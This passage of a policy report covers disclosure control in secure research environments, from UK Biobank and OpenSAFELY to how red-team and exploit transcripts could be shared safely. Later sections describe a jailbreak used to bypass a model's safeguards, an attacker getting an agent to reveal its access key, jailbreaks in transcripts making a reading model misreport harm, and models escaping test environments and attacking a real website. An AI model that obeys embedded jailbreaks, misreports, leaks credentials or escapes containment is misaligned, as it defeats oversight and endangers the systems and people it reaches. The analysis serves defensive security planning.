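*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message to researchers from UK Biobank's chief executive, announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September. At first nobody would be able to download anything. Later in 2026 staff would check a limited number of exports by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027, although the Oversight Committee's annex gives April to June 2027 for its decision-making part. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that before the reopening, outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the bodies supplying health records must approve, and institutions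 must have confirmed the deletion of data from finished projects. It also promises controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could get back in. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (13 November 2026). The latest sign of progress is an event notice, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which invites users to a meeting on 16 December to hear about the "staged reopening" but gives no date for anyone regaining access.

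There is no evidence yet of how the new checks perform, and there won't be much while the platform allows no downloads. The useful figures will be how many exports the checkers refuse, how long honest researchers wait, and how many planted records get past the automated system.

The closure has hurt researchers, some of whom reported missed thesis deadlines and threatened funding. UK Biobank extended projects by six months and waived storage charges. But it also closed every application it had been reviewing (UK Biobank, *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed*, 2026) and postponed its next data release until the first half of 2027.

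Some work may not be possible on the platform. Louise Thomas of the University of Westminster, who develops ways of measuring the body from scans, told the Science Media Centre that her field has to handle the images directly and that training its models can take months. She expects such work to stop if UK Biobank ends the exemptions. Rocher, by contrast, thinks the recommendations are too timid and wants researchers to send their code to the data, as OpenSAFELY users do. Rocher's proposal seems clearly better for counting fractures among people who take a heartburn drug, since the epidemiologist never needed to see a patient's record. It would suit Thomas poorly, because she has to look at the images to find out why a method fails. A data holder that serves both kinds of researcher probably needs to let some work with the data directly and have the others send in their code.

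### How much is a clean record worth?

There seems to be no public register of breaches in secure research environments, and no public report that OpenSAFELY or the Secure Lab has had a theft like UK Biobank's. Desai and colleagues noted a lack of prosecutions, but that can't replace a register, because misuse may never reach a court.

Hospital breach counts have the same problem. International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 to the regulator. The regulator's figures would have included only about one in seven. The trusts also differ in how they monitor access to records, so a trust may record few breaches because it checks less. The ratio can't be applied to research environments, because these breaches involved hospitals' own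 systems.

A little arithmetic shows how far a clean record can mislead. Suppose that each breach has a chance *d* of coming to light, independently of the others. An environment that has had *n* breaches will then have a clean record with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If one breach in ten is discovered, an environment that has had five breaches still has a 59% chance of having no known breaches. That chance drops below 5% only at 29 breaches. If half of all breaches are discovered, it drops below 5% at five.

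Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it depends on the environment's design. OpenSAFELY publishes a log of all code run on patients' records, so outsiders can look for a program that tried to extract them. Its clean record is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that no records were taken. At UK Biobank, *d* was probably low. Its monitoring missed all three listings, and the platform had no known thefts until the anonymous email arrived. Its committee accepts that other institutions may have downloaded records from the platform against the rules.

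Data holders could get better evidence by testing their own security. They could add fake patient records, hire someone to try to extract them with a borrowed account, and publish how often the attempts succeeded and how long it took anyone to notice.

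## How are results checked before they leave a secure environment?

In most secure research environments, two members of staff check every result before it leaves, according to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023). They apply rules and methods called statistical disclosure control, which are meant to stop published statistics from revealing facts about individuals. UK Biobank, by contrast, let researchers export files that nobody had checked.

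*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a manual for researchers and checkers, assumes that nobody is trying to smuggle data out, because a checker probably couldn't detect results that someone had deliberately falsified. Secure environments rely mainly on vetting to keep such people out.

### Small counts and rounding

Suppose the epidemiologist from the last section has counted hip fractures among people in one district who take the heartburn drug. The numbers are invented, but the released columns follow the rules in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*.

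| Age | Patients | Hip fractures | Patients, as released | Hip fractures, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 412 | 3 | 410 | withheld |
| 60–69 | 638 | 14 | 640 | 15 |
| 70–79 | 571 | 38 | 570 | 40 |
| 80 and over | 286 | 52 | 285 | 50 |
| Total | 1,907 | 107 | 1,905 | 105 |

The problem is the 3 in the first row. Someone who knows a man in his fifties who takes the drug and broke his hip can guess that he is one of the three, and may then learn more about him from anything else the paper reports about that group.

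Data holders set a minimum number of people that a released figure must cover. According to Ritchie, three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification. If an average covers two people, each can work out the other's figure from their own. Most organisations require five or ten to leave a margin for error. OpenSAFELY withholds counts of seven or fewer and rounds the rest to the nearest five. It used to withhold only counts up to five, so a published 5, if rounded, could only mean 6 or 7. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the limit to seven and made rounding compulsory.

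Withholding the 3 isn't enough if the true total stays in the table, because 107 − 14 − 38 − 52 = 3. The released total is therefore the sum of the rounded counts that remain. A percentage can also reveal the number. If the paper reported that 0.7% of the patients in their fifties broke a hip, a reader who knew there were about 410 of them could work out that three did. Researchers using OpenSAFELY are supposed to calculate percentages from the rounded counts, but they often forget.

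The epidemiologist could instead merge the two youngest groups, which would give 17 fractures among 1,050 patients. Ritchie notes that researchers are taught to prefer this to withholding cells. The numbers stay accurate, and researchers are more likely to use the same groups in all their tables. But the epidemiologist could then not report separate results for people in their fifties.

### When one contributor dominates a total

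A rule requiring a minimum number of contributors doesn't protect one who accounts for nearly all of a total. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to publish the combined sales of a drug at a district's twelve pharmacies. If one pharmacy made nearly all the sales, the total would reveal roughly how much it sold, even if twelve pharmacies were enough to meet the minimum.

| Pharmacy | Sales |
|---|---|
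| Largest | £880,000 |
| Second largest | £60,000 |
| Other ten together | £60,000 |
| Published total | £1,000,000 |

A sales total of £1 million from twelve pharmacies would satisfy a minimum of ten contributors. But the owner of the second-largest pharmacy can subtract her own £60,000 and conclude that the largest sold at most £940,000, which is within 7% of the true figure.

Checkers have two tests for this. The first divides the sum of all contributions except the two largest by the largest contribution. A common rule requires at least 10%, and here the result is £60,000 ÷ £880,000, or 6.8%. The second measures the two largest contributions' combined share of the total, which is usually limited to 90% and is 94% here, so the total fails both tests.

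A checker who sees only the £1,000,000 can't run either test and has to rely on the researcher's figures or on knowing the market. However, checkers consulted for SACRO said that dominance was rarely a problem outside business data.

### Two harmless tables

The hardest problem to spot is differencing, where two results are safe on their own but reveal something when a reader subtracts one from the other. Suppose the epidemiologist publishes the first row below in one paper and the second row in another.

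| Hip fractures at ages 70–79 | Alcohol dependence recorded | Not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Excluding care-home residents | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every published count is above seven, but the difference between the two rows is one care-home resident. Anyone who knows which resident in their seventies takes the drug and broke a hip learns that the person has a record of alcohol dependence. Rounding solves the problem here, since both rows become 10, 30 and 40.

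Differencing works on averages too. In an example of Ritchie's, the 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. The missing person's earnings are

16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000.

A checker can compare two tables in the same request, but probably won't remember a table that a colleague approved last year. Ritchie reports very little evidence on whether differencing is a real danger in research environments. He expects it mostly within a single project, because separate projects select people in so many different ways that their results are hard to compare. Because of this risk, OpenSAFELY may make researchers who want to rerun a study with a small change wait until enough patients have moved in or out of the data.

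### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

Some data holders apply their rules without exceptions. UK LLC, which links long-running studies of volunteers to official records, does not release any table, chart or text containing a count below ten, including zero. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* explains that its data suppliers have different minimums and a single limit of ten satisfies all of them. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* gives other advantages of fixed rules: researchers know in advance what they can release, everyone is treated the same, and checkers don't need specialist training. A fixed rule also protects checkers from pressure by persistent or senior researchers.

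The case for judgement is that the same number can be harmless in one table and harmful in another. A zero for patients over 80 with a living parent reveals nothing, but a zero for men in a small village earning more than £45,000 reveals that every man there earns £45,000 or less. Large counts can also be harmful. If all 38 patients in their seventies who broke a hip had a record of alcohol dependence, the count would pass any of these minimums but reveal that every patient in the group had such a record.

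Under the approach Ritchie prefers, the minimum is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result is safe, the detail matters to the study and such requests are rare. The checker can also be stricter than the rule when the data is unusually sensitive. Ritchie points out that this allows a data holder to set a high minimum, because researchers can still argue for the few important results that fall below it.

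Checkers still need a method for making these judgements, because nobody can prove that a result could never identify anyone, and a checker who tried to rule out every possibility would never finish. Ritchie tells checkers to assume that a result is safe and then look for a plausible chain of events that would identify someone. His example is a graph of wages by age in which one 19-year-old earns about £70 an hour. That person might be a footballer or an actor, but Ritchie sees very little chance that a reader would work out who it is, and would release the graph.

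This method depends on which chains of events the checker can imagine, and language models now make it easy to try many of them. But the re-identification studies described earlier used long interviews and posts, which give a model far more information than a dot on a graph does.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Ritchie says that most research environments claiming to have fixed rules make occasional exceptions, which can leave researchers with both delay and uncertainty. OpenSAFELY officially relies on judgement but keeps its limits conservative so that checkers seldom need to use it. According to Ritchie's guide, about 90% of requests are routine and need no judgement, 9% need some, and 1% involve new kinds of result for which someone has to write a rule. If those proportions are roughly right, it makes sense to apply fixed rules first and keep the trained checkers for appeals and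 unfamiliar results.

### How OpenSAFELY releases a result

Researchers do the first check. After a program has run on the patient records, those with the right permission can view the totals inside the secure system, where they withhold small counts and round the rest. Until the results are released, researchers may not copy them onto paper, describe them to a colleague or let anyone look over their shoulder.

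Researchers then request only the files they need. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* limits files to 16 megabytes and tables to 5,000 rows, which makes it harder for a large set of records to leave unnoticed. For each group of files, the researcher explains what the variables mean, how many people each result is based on, how the results relate to other tables and what protections are already in place.

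Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, each of the two checkers then approves a file, approves it subject to changes, or rejects it as a type of result that may not leave the secure environment. If they ask for changes, the researcher must resubmit the file. After release, only people with the right role on the project can see the results until publication.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files per request. Researchers received a response within two days in 49% of cases and within seven days in 91%, though a response could be a demand for changes. Of the 75 reviews that checkers timed, about 55% took under ten minutes and 95% under thirty. By late 2022, OpenSAFELY was receiving more than 40 requests a month. If two checkers each spent half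 an hour on 40 requests, they would need 40 hours a month between them, which is a manageable amount of staff time. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most requests are still checked in under seven days.

Checkers mostly find ordinary problems. Unrounded counts cause about 30% of rejections, missing explanations 25%, and small counts that the researcher should have withheld 20%. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types cause about 10% each.

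### Graphs, regressions, code and text

Checkers treat a graph as a table in another form. Each bar in a histogram is a count, so it has to meet the same minimum as a table cell. A scatter plot is harder to clear because each dot may be one person. Some image files also store the exact value of every point, even when a reader can't see it. OpenSAFELY asks for the counts behind every figure and recommends releasing those counts instead of the figure, so researchers can draw the graph outside the secure environment. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service, or HBS (2025), investigates any hidden data in a file as a possible breach.

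Regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as wages depends on several factors at once, are usually much safer. Each estimate depends on everyone in the data, so a reader can't work backwards to one person. Checkers still make sure that the study has more people than estimates, typically at least ten more. If the two numbers were nearly equal, the equation would fit each person almost exactly.

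Checkers should also look for regressions that give the same information as a table of group averages. An exam for checkers included a wage regression with terms for being male, being white and being both. The average wage of women who weren't white was 11.12. Subtracting 2.88 for being male, adding 0.02 for being white and subtracting 0.12 for being both gives 8.14, the exact average for white men. A reader can calculate the averages of all four groups this way, so the checker needs to know how many people are in each. If a group has only one member, the regression reveals that person's wage.

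Code causes little difficulty at OpenSAFELY because researchers write it outside the secure system. In environments where researchers write code inside, a checker has to read it for anything copied from the data, such as a patient's number in a comment. Error logs are riskier because a program that fails may print the record that caused the failure. OpenSAFELY releases these logs only in exceptional cases, after the researcher has deleted all unneeded data.

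Checkers' methods cover little in free text beyond the numbers. "Only seven women took part" contains a count, so the usual minimum applies. But checkers can't use a minimum count to judge whether a paragraph from a patient's notes would identify someone. OpenSAFELY avoids the problem by keeping such text away from researchers. *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice to patients from Clifton Rise Family Practice, lists written notes, letters and images among the things researchers cannot use.

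### Why a trained model is hard to check

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers that a program has adjusted to fit its training records. A checker can't count how many people contributed to each number, because every record may have influenced every number. The model can still reproduce particular records, as UK Biobank's committee warned, and some types of model store some of their training records directly.

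One way to exploit this is membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker who already knows some facts about a patient enters them into the model and compares the confidence of its prediction with its confidence for similar people who weren't in the data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so higher confidence suggests that the patient's record was included. If the model was trained only on patients of an addiction clinic, a correct inference reveals that the person was treated there.

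*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing guidelines didn't satisfactorily cover trained models. The following year, the UK project GRAIMATTER tried to fill the gap with *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022), which contains 99 pages of recommendations on controlling the release of trained models.

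SACRO built on this work with software that assesses a model before and after training. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) explains that the first assessment can warn researchers that a planned model is likely to be too risky to release, so they can avoid training it. After training, the software runs simulated attacks on the finished model and measures how much information it reveals. HIC, the University of Dundee's service for health data, has a similar procedure. Researchers complete a form about the model at the start of the project, and HIC later considers a report on simulated attacks, a risk questionnaire, the contracts and the ethics of the request.

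Passing these tests is weaker evidence than meeting a minimum count, because the software can simulate only the attacks its developers know about. Few people are qualified to interpret the results. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking models "very much a specialist activity". Refusing to release any models would be safer but would prevent other scientists from rerunning a published model to see whether it works, as *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out. The guidance is still developing. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access* lists two conference posters from autumn 2025 on a newer framework, RELEASE-AI.

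### What SACRO automates

The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) software runs the routine tests while the researcher is still working (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022, *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*). The researcher types "acro" before an ordinary command, such as one that makes a table. The software then produces the table and a second one showing which cells fail the tests for small counts or dominance. For regressions, it tests whether there are enough people. By default it requires at least ten people per cell, but each data holder can set its own limits.

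If cells in a table fail the software's tests, the researcher can change the table, let the software blank out those cells, or ask for an exception and give a reason. A human checker sees the results with the failing cells in red and decides whether to release them. A pass means only that the result has met the minimum tests, and SACRO's consensus statement requires at least one person to check every result. Data holders that now use two checkers could switch to one.

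The version Preen and colleagues describe can't compare tables with one another. With the minimum set at eight, it would pass both rows of the care-home example. It also handles only a few kinds of graph. Anything it doesn't support goes to the checker without an automatic assessment.

There is more evidence that the software runs than that it makes checking safer. Its automated tests cover more than 99% of the main program's code. This shows that the developers tested it thoroughly, but not that it catches risky results in real studies. Five UK research environments, including OpenSAFELY, tried installing it and gave feedback. Staff at some environments also acted as researchers, using public datasets. Preen and colleagues do not report measuring how accurate it is or how much time it saves.

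*Testing SACRO in the wild* (Green), written by the development team, describes data services and researchers later starting to use SACRO in their own work. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* project page describes a pilot of semi-automated checking, planned for August 2025 to October 2026, to gather evidence on how to adopt it. When the page was written, staff were still checking every result from the Secure Lab by hand.

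SACRO's team also consulted two existing public panels, one linked to OpenSAFELY and one in Scotland. Panel members saw the benefit of reducing human error, but they worried about the risk of using fewer checkers and wanted clear public explanations of any use of AI. They also wanted checkers trained to stay attentive when the software gives a result a green light. Their concern about attention seems well founded, because a checker who sees hundreds of correct green lights has little reason to look closely at the next one.

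The panels don't show what the general public thinks. Their members already knew about secure research environments, and DARE UK's *SACRO Public Involvement and Engagement Final Report* (2023) itself questions whether they were "truly 'lay'". Only five members sent detailed written comments on the draft statement.

### How often do checkers make mistakes?

There is little evidence on how often checkers make mistakes. OpenSAFELY's figures on rejected requests cover researchers' mistakes that its checkers caught, but not the mistakes both checkers missed or how often the two disagreed. In its consensus statement, SACRO asks research environments to monitor the error rates of both people and software, for example by recording how often the first checker stops a result, but it gives no rates.

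The clearest sign of a problem comes from the exam with the wage regression, in which Ritchie reports that the vast majority of candidates failed to notice that the regression was really a table of averages. The candidates were in training, though, and Ritchie considers such regressions very unlikely in genuine research. He also argues that missing one would usually do little harm, because the averages reveal something about a person only if a group is very small or one member dominates it.

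The exam results suggest that a second checker may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose four in five checkers would miss a certain flaw. Two working independently would both miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). An automatic test for that flaw would probably help more than a third checker with the same training. SACRO's guide proposes such a test for the simplest case, a regression with a single yes-or-no factor.

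## Do controls on projects, people and settings still work when the secret is an exploit?

Statistical agencies and health services designed their controls for personal records. A transcript like the forty-turn session differs in that the harmful part may be only a few lines long, a single reader can misuse it, and defenders need to read the same lines as attackers. This weakens the controls on settings, people and projects to different degrees.

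| Control | What usually holds for personal records | Does it hold for an exploit or jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | What a thief wants is too large to memorise | Not for a single attack, but mostly for a large collection |
| People | Most problems come from careless but honest users | Only partly, because one malicious or hacked reader can release the whole secret |
| Projects | Honest research rarely needs what a thief wants, such as names | Often not, because defenders may need the exact attack |

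### How much can a reader carry out?

A jailbreak of 200 characters is about 35 words long, and most people could memorise it in a few minutes. It takes up about 200 bytes, while the UK Biobank table described earlier takes up about 6.5 megabytes, or 32,500 times as much. Someone typing 200 characters a minute from the screen would copy the jailbreak in one minute and the table in about 542 hours, which is more than thirteen working weeks.

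An environment that blocks downloads therefore protects the table well but does little to protect the jailbreak. The airlock checks files, but the researcher can memorize the jailbreak and type it up at home.

One patient's record is also short enough to memorise, and secure environments have never been able to prevent that. Data holders can accept the risk because the harm is limited to one patient, whom the record usually doesn't name. An exploit of the same length could endanger everyone who runs the affected software.

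Exploits are often longer than jailbreaks. Few people could memorise 5,000 characters of code, though someone could retype it in 25 minutes or photograph the screen. But a skilled reader of the forty-turn session may not need the code. She could remember which library and function contain the flaw and what the function fails to check. From that, she or an AI model could probably write a new exploit.

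A single technique can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic later said the government's concerns followed a report from Amazon researchers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5, and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says it has since trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

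A locked environment still makes it hard to copy a whole collection. Chang and colleagues tested 3,212 jailbreak prompts. If each were 200 characters long, retyping them all would take about 54 hours, and the access logs would record one person opening every file. Without the files, a thief can't easily run thousands of prompts against each new model or train a model on the harmful answers. The environment also prevents accidental uploads like those of UK Biobank's records.

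OpenSAFELY's design would prevent memorisation too, because researchers never see a record. It would work for counting refusals, but not for judging whether the six persuasive messages in the forty-turn session caused the agent to give in.

### One bad reader is enough

Health-data services with a working airlock can concentrate on honest mistakes, because a dishonest researcher can take out only the few records they can memorise or photograph. An exploit may be only a few lines long, so a researcher could take out the whole secret the same way.

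The number of readers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each approved reader has one chance in 1,000 per year of leaking an exploit deliberately or losing control of their account, independently of the others. This rate is invented. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is 2% for 20 readers, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Better vetting would lower the risk from each reader. But cutting the number of readers from 200 to 20 reduces the overall risk about as much as making every reader ten times more reliable.

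Training people to avoid carelessness is still worthwhile, because malicious outsiders often get in through an honest person's mistake. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate advanced models. Two of them are stolen credentials and accidental exposure, and METR experienced both in the spring of 2026.

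### Attacks on an evaluator and a developer

METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check, so anyone on the internet could use the app for several days. An attacker found the server and told an agent to reveal its access key for AI models. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR.

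METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its ordinary work already used enormous numbers of tokens and produced many spurious error messages. The key also had no spending limit. But keeping sensitive access separate limited the damage, since the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the stolen key worked only for public models.

In May a group that seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to advanced models, began a sustained attack on METR. The group used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried passwords in bulk and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished test results. The database behind it was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally put some sensitive model data there.

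An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its earlier logs were probably less complete. The episode also shows how hard it is to find every vulnerability. METR took nearly all its public services offline when it learned of the attack, but it restored the vulnerable one a few days later without noticing the bug.

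Developers have more money for security than METR, but they have more systems to protect. In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, as part of a programme that lets outsiders look for security flaws and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software that Anthropic bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and human resources. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

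Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the purchased tools, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Alex Stamos, a security chief who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*, thought the problem was hard but that Anthropic could have handled it better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

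There is no report that Cathedral accessed any red-team transcripts. But staff who read transcripts also discuss them, and a chat message explaining the flaw in the forty-turn session could be as useful to an attacker as the transcript. Tangermann also mentions the October arrest of a person accused of bugging an OpenAI executive conference room. A data holder that restricts access to its transcripts should apply similar rules to meetings and messages about them.

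### How existing programmes vet people

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, offers one model. Its best-known collection, MIMIC, contains detailed hospital records without patients' names. To use it, researchers must take a course in research on human subjects, get their application approved and sign an agreement, according to MIMIC's instructions. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* says that every user needs individual approval, so a professor can't pass the data on to a class. Under PhysioNet's licence, the user's duties continue after the agreement ends.

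PhysioNet's approach would suit transcripts whose main risk is to privacy, such as one with the customer's complaint but no exploit. The course teaches honest researchers why they should be careful. But a dishonest researcher can also pass it, and approved users can download the files, so the approach would be a poor way to share an exploit nobody had fixed.

AI developers face a problem closer to sharing exploit transcripts when they decide who may use models with fewer restrictions on hacking. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later introduced several levels of access, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

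| Programme | Who can apply | What applicants must provide | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet's credentialed access | Individuals | A course certificate and a signed agreement | Each user needs separate approval |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity and a description of their security work | No default limit |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional security testing, and an assurance that they do background checks | 75 |
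| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations | Proof that they may test critical systems, followed by a review with the US government | 25 |

The evidence applicants submit for Red Team Access is fairly hard to fake. A security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in an independent register. But this evidence shows skill and experience, not good intentions, and someone who has found software flaws professionally is also better able to use a leaked exploit.

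These requirements could also exclude people with good reasons to read transcripts. A psychologist who studies how testers persuade models may have no security qualifications, and Anthropic limits individual researchers to Defense Access. A vetted security firm could check the exploit while the psychologist reads the persuasive messages. Anthropic already allows a similar division of labour, in which a firm's staff use the model and its customers see only the finished work.

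Biology programmes rely heavily on institutions. OpenAI asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*), and for another programme it considers applicants' biosafety and security controls (*Life Science Research Special Access Program*). Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a biology programme it was developing with the US government (*Expanding support for scientists*). Institutions can train and discipline their staff, but two institutions that UK Biobank had vetted reported that people without approval had used colleagues' logins.

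Partners are another weak point. Days after Mythos Preview's limited release, a small unauthorised group reportedly got into it through a contractor's system (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic said it was investigating. Even 40 approved organisations can have many contractors whom nobody has vetted individually.

Checking nationality is harder for the users of a large service than for a small group of readers. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. A data holder with 20 readers could check each reader's passport before giving access.

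Vetting also has to do more for transcripts than for models. A developer can watch how people use its model and withdraw their access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only when the developer compares many requests, and reports that Anthropic caught several attacks involving customers' compromised accounts or keys this way. But someone who has read a transcript can use the exploit elsewhere, with other software, months later, even if the data holder has closed their account.

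### Can anyone verify a defensive purpose?

Reviewers of health research can often spot an unsuitable project from the data it requests. The epidemiologist needs drug codes and fracture dates to study hip fractures. If he also requested patients' names and addresses, a reviewer would ask why.

A good request for an exploit or jailbreak may look identical to a bad one, since defenders and attackers often need the same text. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls hacking abilities "inherently dual-use" and argues that the risk also depends on who the user is and how much access they have. The same problem arises in biology, where Anthropic says malicious users disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

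Developers partly address the problem by sorting activities instead of motives. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier description of its rules, separates activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those with legitimate uses, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. Verified defenders could apply for permission to do the second kind of work, but not the first. A data holder could likewise reject a project to build ransomware from its transcripts. But almost everyone who wants to read an exploit will describe a legitimate use, whatever they intend.

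Reviewers can check some facts that make a defensive purpose more believable. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The maintainers of the library in the forty-turn session could prove their role, and they have the strongest claim to see the exploit because they have to fix the vulnerability. Academics seldom have such authority over the software they study.

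Reviewers can also ask whether a project needs the exploit. A study of the agent's refusal at turn 15 doesn't need turns 22 to 36, so the data holder can redact them. If redaction isn't practical, the data holder can compare the access logs with the approved plan. A researcher who was supposed to count refusals but spent three days on the exploit should have to explain why. Logs are much less useful when someone has permission to study the exploit, because an honest researcher and a thief would open the same pages.

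A convincing application is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Project review is more useful for keeping researchers away from exploits they don't need, which also reduces the number of people who could leak each one.

### Why researchers need an AI model inside

Most secure environments provide software for statistics. Researchers who study agent transcripts also need an AI model to search and summarise the text. A transcript of 2.5 million tokens is about 1.9 million words long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 125 hours to finish it. This is why METR's investigators at OpenAI relied on AI models to read transcripts.

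The easiest option is to send the text to a commercial model over the internet, but this gives another company a copy. The developer whose transcripts are under study may object most strongly if that company is a competitor. The connection also makes the environment less isolated.

PhysioNet has already faced this problem with hospital records. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers not to send data to OpenAI's services and suggested Microsoft's Azure version instead, provided they opted out of human review. Its current advice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running a model on the researcher's own computers. Researchers who use an outside service must make sure it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let anyone read it. PhysioNet warns that even services that promise to keep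 nothing may store some data in logs or temporary files, and that it can't check their practices.

When researchers use an AI model to study transcripts with exploits, the data holder may want the model's provider to keep no data, while the provider insists on keeping a record. Hospital records don't usually create this conflict. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to explain an exploit, or the request may trigger the provider's safeguards. Researchers can apply for a less restricted model, but providers want to monitor what people do with those models. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain data, with some exceptions, and OpenAI says that services which keep no data may come with limits. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud systems they control. This could help, but it was not yet generally available when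 Anthropic updated its rules in October.

Running an open-weight model inside the environment avoids the conflict because no data has to leave. But the data holder has to pay for the computers, and the model may make more mistakes than the best commercial ones.

### What could the model do wrong?

A model that reads transcripts well makes the memorisation problem worse because it can reduce 1.9 million words to one sentence that identifies the flaw. Without the model, a thief might spend weeks looking for the important passage. The data holder could log every question and limit some researchers to counts and labels, such as how often an agent refused, but a researcher who needs to understand the exploit would need a fuller answer.

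The transcripts can also mislead the model that reads them. They contain wording that has caused one model to break its rules, and such wording often works on others. A jailbreak in a transcript could make the reading model ignore its task or report that nothing harmful happened. Researchers should therefore check a sample of its answers against the original text, including transcripts that it labelled harmless.

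A more capable model might even break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic's own models had also reached the internet and entered three organisations' systems, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes another case, in which the testing company Irregular intended to keep an OpenAI model off the internet but made a similar mistake, and the model attacked a real website.

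These models were doing hacking tests, and Anthropic's were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. A model that only summarises text is less likely to attack anything, but one with the same abilities and access to working exploits still poses a risk that the designers of health-data environments never had to consider.

The data holder can reduce that risk by giving the model read-only files, no internet connection and no access keys. The attacker at METR got a key just by asking an agent for it, and an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. These limits also prevent the model from running an exploit to see whether it works. Researchers who need to regrade an attack should do that on a separate, disposable machine that contains the target software and none of the other transcripts.

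## How can results drawn from exploit transcripts be checked before release?

Suppose a team has studied an archive of 2,000 red-team transcripts in a secure research environment and wants to publish this table. The figures are invented for this example.

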